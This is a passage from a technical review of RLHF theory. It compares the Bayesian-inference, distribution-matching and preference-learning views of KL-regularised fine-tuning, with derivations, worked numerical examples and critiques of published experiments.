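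- GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sampled response relative to others for the same prompt. It does not minimise a loss on labelled pairs.

The survey explains mode collapse in contradictory ways that lead to opposite advice. Its introduction attributes the collapse to strong KL penalties, which suggests lowering β. But in its table of failure modes, the survey recommends a stronger penalty, which is the remedy that works at the exact optimum.

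To show that their classification is predictive, Raheja and Pochhi explain results that were already known. They say that a theorem about coverage "predicts" when PPO beats DPO, but the theorem and the comparisons all come from papers published in 2024. They also explain SimPO's strong results, which were also already known, by its length normalisation, its margin and its lack of a reference model. To make a prediction in the ordinary sense, they would have to name an untried combination of preference model, regulariser and data, and say how it will fail.

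Earlier evidence goes against one part of the SimPO explanation. Raheja and Pochhi say that the margin supplies regularisation that DPO lacks, which suggests that adding a margin to DPO should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found no improvement, with or without length normalisation. DPO's performance fell steadily as the margin grew. They concluded that SimPO's margin serves the same function as the reference model that SimPO leaves out.

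## The view that RLHF is Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley) offers a reason for using KL as the penalty. It treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, then derives the KL penalty from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

### The reference model as a prior

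Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probability of each hypothesis.

Here the hypotheses are responses, and the prior is π_ref(y). The evidence is an invented event O, that the response is "optimal", with likelihood

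P(O | y) = e^(r(y)/β).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or negative. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting it from all of them achieves this without affecting the posterior, which is

P(y | O) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is the reward-tilted distribution. In the three-response example, shifting the rewards of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 2 to −2, −1 and 0 gives likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1 at β = 1. Sampling responses from the reference model and keeping each one with that probability leaves about 38% of them. Of these, 18% are A, 29% are B and 53% are C, the same proportions as at the KL-regularised optimum. RLHF is meant to train a model that produces this filtered distribution directly. Halving β squares every likelihood, which is equivalent to making each response pass the same check twice.

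Sometimes the evidence is literally a probability. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. Practice usually differs from this. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) used the log of a classifier's probability that a text was positive in tone, but set β to 0.1, a typical value. Their target therefore weights each text by the tenth power of that probability. A text rated 90% likely to be positive has a weight of 0.35, and one rated 50% likely has a weight of 0.001. In effect, the same evidence counts ten times, and Bayes' rule gives no reason for choosing ten. Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

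### Training as variational inference

The posterior is a formula, but a developer needs a model that can write text. Variational inference is a standard way to approximate a distribution that is hard to sample from. It adjusts a second distribution, which is easy to sample from, to make the KL divergence between the two as small as possible.

The derivation starts from log Z, the log-probability of the evidence. For any policy π,

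log Z = log E_π[ e^(r/β) π_ref/π ] ≥ E_π[ r/β ] − KL(π‖π_ref),

because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. Multiplied by β, it is the RLHF objective J(π). The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π_opt), where π_opt is the posterior. This is the earlier identity, J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt), reached from Bayes' rule.

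The penalty in J(π) is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, while training as a whole minimises the policy's KL divergence from the posterior.

### The argument against pure reward maximisation

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that maximising reward without the penalty is the wrong formal goal for a language model. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy writes only that response. Better exploration would not change this, because it would not change which policy is optimal. They argue that a perfect reward would not help either, since people would not want a model that can write only one thing, however good. Even in translation or question answering, where one good answer may be enough, a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and combining many samples often works better than taking the single most likely output.

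They also make what they call a "double dissociation" argument. Reinforcement learning without divergence minimisation makes models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that divergence minimisation explains the success of RLHF. However, those other methods also need a score or a rule that specifies which outputs people want, because without it they would leave the reference model unchanged. The argument therefore shows that the penalty is necessary, but it doesn't show that RLHF could work without the reward.

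Other alignment researchers reject the premise that a good policy should be random. If a user asks for the shortest route through a maze, for example, the policy should always give the shortest route. If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward could score the whole set and give repetitive sets a lower score. These researchers see no obvious reason why staying close to internet text should produce the right kind of variety. They regard the KL penalty as a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up.

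One reply is that nobody can write down a perfect reward. The reference model already reflects much human knowledge and many human norms, so feedback only has to adjust it, and the reward model only has to be accurate on familiar kinds of text. Another reply is that some developers want a model that predicts rather than acts, and for them a conditioned version of the original predictor is the right target.

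The Bayesian argument is therefore convincing for predictors and for open-ended writing, but much weaker for an agent with a well-defined task. *Agentic Monte Carlo* does extend the mathematics to agents by proving the same identity for whole sequences of states. But if the agent's environment is random, the posterior also makes lucky events more probable, which no policy can do.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

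The most useful part of the Bayesian view is the distinction Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw between modelling, which means choosing a target distribution, and inference, which means producing samples from it. RLHF can fail at modelling if the target misrepresents what people want, or at inference if the policy doesn't match the target distribution. Before training the policy, a developer could in principle check the target by sampling from it with a slow but accurate method.

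Distribution matching methods start by specifying a target distribution. The target may be the reference model with all unacceptable texts removed, the reward-tilted distribution, or a distribution with a property that only a set of texts can have, such as half of its biographies being about women. An early method, Generative Distributional Control (GDC), trains the policy π to minimise the forward KL from the target p, KL(p‖π).

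Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, say that reward maximisation cannot express goals such as gender balance, because a reward scores one text at a time. This is true without a KL penalty. With the penalty, a reward can express such goals, because GDC's target distribution for them is the reference model's distribution tilted by a reward. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's biographies are about women. If β is the weight of the penalty, a bonus of β log 4 for each of these biographies multiplies their odds by four, which makes the optimum exactly balanced. Without the penalty, the same bonus would make every biography about a woman. The right bonus depends on the reference model's frequencies, which someone has to estimate. *MaD-RL* (2026) instead bases rewards on how far a model's outputs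 are from a distribution that the user specifies.

GDC's training step resembles reinforcement learning with p(y)/π(y) as the reward. But the average of p/π over the policy's own responses is 1 for any policy that can produce every response the target can, so there is nothing to maximise. Korbak and colleagues still used the resemblance to borrow a standard technique from reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. This made training more stable and reduced the number of samples needed.

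### Different divergences, one target

If the target is fixed, a developer can still choose how to measure the policy's distance from it. Go and colleagues devised f-DPG to compare these choices. It can minimise any f-divergence from the policy to any target whose relative probabilities a program can compute, using the gradient

∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y) ].

Here the target distribution p stays the same, and f only determines how strongly each mismatch between p and the policy π affects training. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence, by contrast, changes the optimum. The policy samples a response y and receives a reward that depends on u = p(y)/π(y), which is above 1 if the policy produces y too rarely and below 1 if it produces y too often.

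The table shows these rewards, up to a constant, and the results of training the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 towards the positive-tone target. Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to one another, and a lower perplexity means more fluent text.

| Divergence minimised | Reward | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
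| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + u) − log 2 | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Reverse KL | log u | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Training on reverse KL, the divergence that RLHF minimises, produced the most positive and fluent text, but also the most repetitive. The entropy gap is within the reported standard deviations, but the Self-BLEU gap is well outside them. Training on reverse KL reduced that divergence more than any other method did, but it did not reduce the other three. Each of the other methods reduced all four. The reward formula suggests why, since log u falls without limit as u approaches zero. The policy therefore learns above all to avoid text that the target makes improbable, and it loses much less by ignoring some of the text that the target makes probable.

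Forward KL has the opposite weakness. Its reward is very large in the rare cases when the policy writes something it should write far more often, which makes training noisy. When Go and colleagues trained models to include particular words, some of which appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the original model's texts, the forward KL method did worst on every divergence they measured, including forward KL. In all their experiments, Jensen–Shannon, whose reward changes more gently in both directions, gave a good balance between meeting the goal and keeping variety. The differences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

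In theory, the choice of divergence should not matter if the policy can represent the target, because every divergence is then zero at the same point. If it cannot, each divergence selects a different compromise. Suppose the target gives two good answers 49.5% each and a bad answer 1%, and the policy can only write the first good answer 98% of the time and the others 1% each, or write all three equally often. Reverse KL is lower for the first option (0.63 against 0.91), and forward KL is lower for the second (0.36 against 1.59).

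Go and colleagues tested this explanation by choosing a target that the policy could certainly represent. They took a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews and tried to turn it back into the original. Under reverse KL, variety dropped sharply at first but then recovered, and the model converged on the target. Forward KL still learned more slowly. The limits of the policy can therefore explain why reverse KL permanently loses variety in other tasks, but not why forward KL learns slowly; noise explains that better. This was a single, rather artificial task, so it does not show how much of the loss in larger models has the same cause.

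Later papers disagree about whether the loss of variety comes from the target or the approximation. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute it to the approximation. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the posterior approaches the reference model with wrong answers removed as β approaches zero, so it keeps all the variety among right answers. Using a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL, they trained models to write computer-checked proofs. Models trained near reverse KL solved the most problems on the first attempt, while those trained near forward KL solved the most when allowed 256 attempts.

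GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target posterior causes mode collapse. If the reference model writes one correct proof 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and both earn the same reward, the first is 100 times as likely as the second under the posterior at every β. They correct this by raising the reward of rare good answers. Adding β log 100 to the second proof's reward would make the two proofs equally likely. The correction increased variety without reducing quality in their experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

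The two diagnoses are compatible. Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the reference model's variety, while GX-Chen and colleagues want more variety than the reference model's proportions allow. The distinction between modelling and inference shows that these are different goals with their own remedies.

### Best-of-n sampling

Some methods approximate the posterior without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that if each response has at least a probability γ of being good, (1/γ) log(1/ε) samples are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. If only C counts as good in the three-response example, γ is 0.2, and 24 samples give at least a 99% chance of including C, though best-of-n returns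 it only if the reward model scores it highest.

With n = 3, best-of-n returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. This distribution is only 0.02 nats from the posterior at β = 1, where the probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, the best-of-n probabilities would stay the same, whereas sampling from the posterior would return C almost every time.

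As n grows, best-of-n converges on the highest-reward response, so raising n does not improve its approximation of the posterior for a fixed β. In an experiment in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), 256 outputs chosen with n = 8 included 82 distinct texts, and 256 chosen with n = 64 included 17. Picking one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), does converge on the posterior as n grows.

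### What the Bayesian view predicts

For a known reward, a fixed β and a given training algorithm, the Bayesian view and the reward view lead to the same objective and training steps, so no experiment could favour one over the other. The claim that a trained model approximates a posterior is also too easy to satisfy, because any trained model is the exact posterior for some reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward from the log-ratio of a desired distribution to the reference model, which makes the desired distribution the exact optimum. The same construction works for any distribution over responses that the reference model could write.

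One practical objection is that RLHF may not need an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses how to use language models safely as predictors, notes that these penalties often change little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence, and that a well-tuned PPO, which limits the size of each update, may not need one at all. Defenders answer that early stopping and small updates are implicit KL penalties, so training still updates a prior. But any policy is the posterior for some reward, so this answer is empty unless they specify the reward and β in advance.

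Bai and colleagues found that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention that their view does not explain this regularity, but the posterior formula partly explains it. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the posterior raises average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), a square-root law. However, the formula describes finished optima at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues observed the pattern during training. The reward view implies the same law because it has the same optimum.

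### When the reward is uncertain

The two views do differ when the reward itself is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's single score with a probability distribution over scores and ask what number should take its place in the objective. They derive two answers:

effective reward = ±β log E[ e^(±r/β) ].

The plus sign comes from Bayes' rule and the minus sign from planning for the worst case. If a response's reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and β = 1, the Bayesian value is log((e¹ + e³)/2) ≈ 2.43 and the robust value is −log((e⁻¹ + e⁻³)/2) ≈ 1.57. Averaging the RLHF objective over the uncertainty is equivalent to using the mean reward, 2, because the objective is linear in the reward.

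The Bayesian answer exceeds the mean because it averages likelihoods, which grow exponentially with reward. Rewards of 1 and 3 have relative likelihoods of 2.7 and 20.1, which average 11.4, compared with 7.4 for a certain reward of 2. If the uncertain and certain responses are equally likely under the prior, the uncertain one is therefore about 1.5 times as likely under the posterior.

The robust answer assumes that an adversary can shift the probabilities of the two rewards, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The adversary minimizes the average reward plus this penalty by making the low reward 88% likely. The average reward falls to 1.24 and the penalty is 0.33, for a total of 1.57.

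If the reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two answers are μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). The robust formula also covers several existing methods that train a group of reward models and combine their scores. A very large β gives the average score, and a β near zero gives the lowest. Another common method, subtracting a multiple of the variance, is exact for a normal distribution but can be very inaccurate for others. If rewards of 1 and 3 are equally likely and β = 0.1, it gives −3, which is lower than either possible reward, while the exact robust answer is 1.07.

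Hahami and colleagues recommend the robust version as a defence against policies that exploit errors in the reward model. This is awkward for the Bayesian view, whose defenders present the prior as protection against such errors. The prior does limit how far the policy can move, but Bayes' rule with this likelihood steers the policy towards responses that the reward model is unsure about. The robust version needs reliable estimates of uncertainty, and with five reward models the typical error in the estimated variance alone is about 71%. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so whether their formula works better in training than existing ways of combining reward models remains untested.

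## The view that alignment is learning a target distribution from comparisons

*Beyond RLHF* tries to specify a best policy without a reward, which both the reward view and the Bayesian view require. It assumes that an ideal language model exists, that people's comparisons depend on its probabilities, and that the aim of alignment is to recover it. Yun, Kim and colleagues presented an earlier version of the theory as *Alignment as Distribution Learning*.

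The motivation for this view is that existing proofs assume the RLHF objective, although the alignment problem is not defined in terms of rewards. *Beyond RLHF* calls such proofs tautological. Analyses of DPO and two-stage RLHF also measure error against different targets, so their guarantees are not comparable. Defining a single target before choosing a training objective would address both problems.

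### An ideal model in place of the reward

Write π* for the ideal model. The central assumption, for some γ > 0, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π*(y₁)^γ / ( π*(y₁)^γ + π*(y₂)^γ ).

The odds of preferring one response to another are therefore the ratio of their ideal probabilities, raised to the power γ. If the ideal model is four times as likely to generate y₁ as y₂, people choose y₁ 80% of the time when γ is 1 and 67% of the time when γ is 0.5. This is the Bradley–Terry model with γ log π* as the reward.

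In the three-response example, where the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, the ideal model π* at γ = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The two differ because the RLHF optimum is weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which aren't part of the definition of π*.

Under this assumption, disagreement between people means that the ideal model should vary its responses. People pick the vague response A over the clear response C 12% of the time, so the ideal model must sometimes write A. That makes sense if A serves some readers better. But if people picked A only because they weren't paying attention, the model is reproducing labelling errors, and a good model would never write A.

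### Three training objectives

Preference maximum likelihood (PMLE) chooses the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. Each comparison contributes the loss

−log σ( γ log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) ).

PMLE's loss is DPO's loss without the reference model. If people choose as the theory assumes, the policy that minimizes PMLE's loss is the target distribution π*, whereas the policy that minimizes DPO's loss with β = γ is proportional to π_ref π*. In practice, PMLE adds an explicit KL penalty, which DPO lacks.

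Preference distillation first trains a reward model r̂, then uses σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)) to estimate how often people would choose y₁ over y₂. The policy learns to reproduce that percentage instead of a single recorded choice. REBEL, the closest existing method, uses squared error to fit the difference between two responses' values of log(π/π_ref) to a multiple of their reward gap. *Beyond RLHF* objects that the statistics of comparisons give no reason to prefer squared error to other measures. Distillation closely resembles the KL version of NVIDIA's RPO, but leaves out the reference model.

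The third objective minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the ideal model. Since log π* is r/γ plus a constant,

γ KL(π‖π*) = −E_π[ r ] − γ H(π) + constant,

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are. The best policy therefore maximises reward plus γ times entropy. Putting in the learned reward and adding the usual penalty gives the objective

E_π[ r̂ ] + γ H(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

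whose optimum is proportional to π_ref^α e^(r̂/(β+γ)), with α = β/(β+γ). Because α is below 1, it flattens the reference model and leaves more room for responses that the reference model rarely writes.

*Beyond RLHF* presents this as a justification of RLHF "up to a minor correction", since setting γ to zero leaves the RLHF objective. But when γ is zero, the central assumption makes either response equally likely to win any comparison, so comparisons carry no information about π*. The theory derives reward plus entropy, which amounts to RLHF with a reference model that gives every possible string the same probability. The paper introduces the term that keeps the policy near an actual pretrained model only afterwards, as a natural addition, and the theorems set its weight to zero. The derivation therefore justifies keeping the policy random but not keeping it near the reference model.

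### The dilemma over β

If the assumption holds and the reward is exact, the RLHF optimum is proportional to π_ref π*^(γ/β). So in general, RLHF does not converge to π*, whether β is fixed or shrinks as data accumulate.

*Beyond RLHF* tested this on ten prompts with ten possible responses each, using between 32 and 65,536 comparisons and tuning β separately for each sample size. The reverse KL method converged to π*, but RLHF did not.

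How much this matters depends on the reference model. In the three-response example, RLHF with β = 0.69 gives probabilities of 0.092, 0.236 and 0.671, about 0.0002 nats from the ideal model at γ = 1. The gap is this small partly because the reference model's log-probabilities happen to decrease almost linearly as reward rises. If the reference model produced B 10% of the time and A and C 45% each, the best β would leave a gap of 0.14 nats. In the experiment, the reverse KL method also used the true value of γ, which a developer would not know.

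### Comparisons do not reveal γ

People's choices depend only on the product γ log π*, so no number of comparisons can separate γ from π*. Every row below predicts the same choices between A, B and C.

| Assumed γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

More data would give more precise estimates of the reward gaps, but would never favour one row over another. *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting for the developer to tune, usually between 0 and 1, and its language-model runs used values between 0.005 and 0.1. In effect γ replaces β in setting how strongly the policy should concentrate on the best responses. If the true value is 1 and the developer assumes 0.5, the reverse KL method converges on a policy 0.16 nats from the ideal model, while plain RLHF with β = 1 ends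 up 0.05 nats away. Determining γ would require another kind of evidence, such as a sample of text known to come from the ideal model.

The ambiguity goes further than γ. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already worked out the γ = 1 case. They showed that a reward model trained on comparisons estimates, up to a constant, the log of an annotator's "implicit preference distribution" p*. They then allowed annotators to follow any rule of the form

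P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( Ω(y₁) − Ω(y₂) ), with Ω(y) = f(y) log p*(y) + g(y) and f(y) > 0.

If the model in training uses the same f and g as the annotator, the best policy is p*. The assumption in *Beyond RLHF* corresponds to f = γ and g = 0. DPO corresponds to f = β and g = −β log π_ref, which would suit annotators who reward a response for improving on what the reference model would have written. DPO recovers p* from such annotators, but if annotators follow the γ = 1 rule, it converges to π_ref p*^(1/β), a formula that Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed in a one-dimensional simulation.

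Both kinds of annotator can make identical choices. The comparisons determine only the reward gaps between responses, so the target distribution also depends on an assumption about the annotators. In the three-response example at β = 1, the ideal model gives the responses probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 under the DPO reading of the comparisons, and 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 under the γ = 1 reading. If g can be any function, every distribution that gives each response a nonzero probability fits the data perfectly.

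### Testing the assumption on text

Comparisons cannot show which reading is right, but a reading may still imply implausible preferences. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so long texts have low probabilities even under a model that writes only long texts. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used it as a synthetic annotator following the γ = 1 rule. It preferred sentences of 20 tokens or fewer to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time. In real preference datasets, annotators choose the longer text slightly more often.

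Dividing each log-probability by the length of the text reduced the 97% to 5%. SimPO makes the same division, and this argument for it is better than most because it starts from how annotators behave. A small γ weakens the bias without removing it. If each token lowers the log-probability by 3 nats, a text that is 15 tokens longer than an equally good rival almost never wins at γ = 1, and wins 39% of the time at γ = 0.01.

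Pooling annotators' choices can also teach a model to favour something none of them wants. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, and fitted a single preference distribution to their combined choices. The fitted distribution favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. Similarly, when one synthetic annotator favoured short sentences and another favoured long ones, the trained model wrote many of medium length. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model correctly learned to write both.

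### What the convergence theorems guarantee

*Beyond RLHF* proves that all three of its objectives approach π* as the number of comparisons n grows, with an error of order 1/n. The theorems assume that:

- people choose according to the formula above, with a known γ;
- the comparisons are independent, and both responses in a pair come from the same distribution μ;
- the set of candidate policies, Π, is finite and contains π*;
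- under every candidate, the log-probability of any response lies within R nats of its average over μ;
- a policy's squared error in log-probability, after centring, is at most C_Π times as large on the ideal model's responses as on the data;
- training finds the exact minimum of the loss, with no KL penalty towards the reference model.

Distillation and reverse KL also need a finite class of reward models, ℛ, that contains the true reward, and a policy class that contains every distribution those reward models imply.

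With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants that depend on R, the error KL(π*‖π) for PMLE is at most

(C_Π/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

Distillation has the same rate. For reverse KL the bound is

ln(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_ℛ/γ²) · ln(|ℛ|/δ)/n,

where C_ℛ is the coverage constant for the reward models.

The proof for PMLE first shows that, on pairs from μ, the mean squared error of the fitted preference probabilities is at most 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. Converting the probabilities back into reward gaps increases this error, because near 0% or 100% a small error in a probability corresponds to a large error in the reward. The coverage constant then extends the bound from the data to the ideal model's responses. Finally, an inequality between KL divergence and squared log-ratios gives a bound on KL without the square root that would have slowed the rate to 1/√n. Zhang's 2026 paper on preference distillation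 gives its own proof of the first step for a finite class of preference models, without assuming an ideal language model.

The omitted constants are very large. In the three-response example at γ = 1, with data from the reference model, R is at least 1.3, and the full expression in the proof puts a factor of about 12 million in front of C_Π ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The bound is very loose, since a few thousand comparisons would be enough to estimate those three probabilities well. The factor grows roughly as e^((8+4γ)R), or e^(12R) at γ = 1, and the log-probabilities of two ordinary paragraphs can differ by tens of nats. *Beyond RLHF* acknowledges this exponential dependence and suggests that a KL penalty towards a good reference model might remove it. For now, the theorems describe how error eventually shrinks but don't give a usable estimate of how many comparisons a developer needs.

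It is unclear whether practical RLHF comes close to this regime. In their sentence experiments, Dumoulin and colleagues trained the model on only 32,768 comparisons, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and sentences of up to 50 tokens. They suggest two possible reasons why training still worked. Natural text may occupy a small region that the pretrained model already covers, or a few comparisons may be enough to push a model in the right direction without recovering the distribution. If the second explanation is right, convergence to π* explains little of RLHF's success. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) says that learning flexible distributions from comparisons had "remained elusive" through two decades of research, and proposes its own method.

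### The explanation of why RLHF beats DPO

*Beyond RLHF* argues that the two bounds explain why RLHF usually does better than DPO. PMLE, the stand-in for DPO, fits a large policy to the responses in the dataset, and its bound is worse when the dataset doesn't cover the whole policy class well. Reverse KL, the stand-in for RLHF, uses those responses only to fit a reward model, then compares the policy with the learned target over all possible responses. If reward models are much simpler than policies, C_ℛ ln|ℛ| is far smaller than C_Π ln|Π|.

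If the reward class is as rich as the policy class, the two coverage terms are equal, and reverse KL has the larger bound because of its extra ln(|Π|/δ)/n term. The theory therefore predicts an advantage for reverse KL only when a simple class of reward models contains the true reward. One explanation from the maximum-likelihood view of preference training relies on the same premise. *Beyond RLHF* describes such a class as a shallow network on top of a frozen language model. In its summarisation experiments, however, the reward model was a fine-tuned copy of the language model with a scoring head, which is not obviously simpler than the policy.

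The argument compares only upper bounds on error, and it doesn't cover the methods that people actually compare. Under the theory's assumption, DPO and RLHF with the same β converge on the same distribution, π_ref π*^(γ/β), so in general neither reaches π*, and the theorems don't establish which is closer after a given number of comparisons. The reverse KL theorem also assumes perfect optimisation over every possible response, which reinforcement learning only approximates, and even that takes considerable computation. The theory identifies a plausible mechanism, since a method that needs the labelled data only for a small model has less to learn from them, but it doesn't establish that this mechanism produces the advantage.

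### The experiments

*Beyond RLHF* compared each objective with its closest counterpart on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries of 600 test posts against human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones, and the KL divergence from the reference model in nats.

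| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.0 | 33.5 | 50.6 | 65.0 |
| PMLE | 46.0 | 19.6 | 48.6 | 30.4 |
| REBEL | 59.5 | 31.7 | 70.1 | 18.3 |
| Preference distillation | 62.5 | 33.3 | 75.8 | 19.4 |
| RLHF | 60.0 | 24.4 | 74.0 | 15.6 |
| Reverse KL | 61.5 | 23.9 | 74.6 | 15.5 |

The new objectives did better in five of the six pairings, but mostly by small margins. With 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, and variation between training runs would add to that. Only distillation's lead of 5.7 points over REBEL at 2.8 billion parameters stands out. That result agrees with the RPO experiments at NVIDIA, where matching preference probabilities also beat matching reward gaps by squared error.

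Reverse KL and RLHF could hardly have produced different results, because the experiments applied very little of the correction that the theory recommends. For models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the appendix lists an entropy weight of 0.01 and a KL weight of 0.05 for reverse KL. In the formula for its optimum, these settings give a reward weight of 1/0.06 and raise the reference model to the power 0.83. RLHF with the same KL weight has a reward weight of 1/0.05 and a power of 1.

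The much larger gap, of 13 to 27 points, separates DPO and PMLE from the four methods that used a reward model and fresh samples. This gap fits the theory's explanation of the RLHF advantage, but the two groups also differed in other ways. DPO and PMLE trained for one pass over the data, and the others for about eight and a half. On four A100 processors, DPO took about 3 hours, PMLE 6 hours and the others two and a half days. The temperature used to sample summaries, which controls how random a model's choices are, was 0.1 for DPO and PMLE and 0.7 for the others.

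Distillation was the most successful method, but the theorems about it don't cover the way it was run. One theorem covers training on the responses in the preference dataset, and *Beyond RLHF* cites this reliance on the dataset to explain why the bound is worse than the one for reverse KL. Another covers responses from a fixed base model. The experiments followed REBEL's code and drew new responses from the current policy at every step. The results therefore support distillation with online samples but don't test the offline version.

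In a second experiment, *Beyond RLHF* trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, with distillation and with REBEL. It hypothesised that learning a distribution would damage the model's existing abilities less than maximising reward does. Averaged over six standard tests, the starting model scored 68.1, REBEL 68.2 and distillation 68.3. Neither method lowered the average, so these scores don't show that distillation does less damage. Distillation also had a higher average score from the reward model, 2,697 against 2,610 for REBEL. *Beyond RLHF* counts this as support for its assumption about preferences, but a higher learned reward shows only that the policy optimised that reward further. The paper gives no measure of variation between runs for this comparison.

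### Separating preferred from rejected responses

Another group of theories starts from the responses that won and lost, without positing an ideal model behind them. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, argue that preference methods estimate how far the distribution of preferred responses, D⁺, is from that of rejected responses, D⁻. For the KL divergence, one such loss is

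−E_D⁺[ r̂(y) ] + E_D⁻[ e^(r̂(y) − 1) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). If r̂ could be any function, the lowest possible loss would be exactly −KL(D⁺‖D⁻), reached when r̂ is 1 plus the log of the ratio between the two distributions. (A policy's probabilities must sum to one, so r̂ is not quite free.) The divergence belongs to the dataset, and training does not change it. What training changes is the policy, which learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

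Haldar and colleagues match KTO to total variation. They match BCO to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, since it trains the policy as a classifier of good and bad responses. DPO matches no standard divergence, so they define one from its loss. Their claim is therefore true of DPO by definition and explains little about it. At convergence, the policy is the reference model reweighted towards responses that are more common among the winners than among the losers.

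In the three-response example, if the reference model writes both responses in each pair, the winners are 35% A, 34% B and 30% C, and the losers are 65% A, 26% B and 10% C. A is the most common winner only because the reference model writes it often. Reweighting the reference model by the ratio of winners to losers at β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.21 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.49 for C, which is fairly close to the RLHF optimum.

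*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) proves that its method converges to the true distribution of preferred responses without any model of how people choose. In the paper's experiments, the method matched or beat KTO and BCO. Trained on the winners above, though, it would learn to write the vague response A more often than any other. Because the method assumes nothing about how people choose, its target depends on who wrote the candidate responses. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* generalises DPO by matching the ratios between a target policy's probabilities. Those ratios determine the policy, but comparisons determine the ratios only after someone has chosen γ and the role of the reference model.

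Unlike most of these theories, the divergence account also leads to a claim about a trained model's internal representations. Haldar and colleagues argue that safety training makes safe and harmful prompts separate in these representations. They predict stronger separation when the data pair safe prompts with compliance and harmful ones with refusal than when the data consist of ordinary preferences, and their experiments support this. Models with greater separation were also harder to trick into harmful answers, but this correlation doesn't establish whether the separation makes a model robust or only occurs alongside whatever does.

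*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the account to reinforcement learning, where a program or reward model scores the policy's own responses. Responses with above-average reward serve as the preferred ones and those with below-average reward as the rejected ones. The two groups never overlap, so any divergence between them is at its maximum whatever the rewards are, and estimating it provides no information. The useful result is a theorem that, with unlimited samples and suitable settings, average reward rises every round until the policy writes only the responses with the highest reward.

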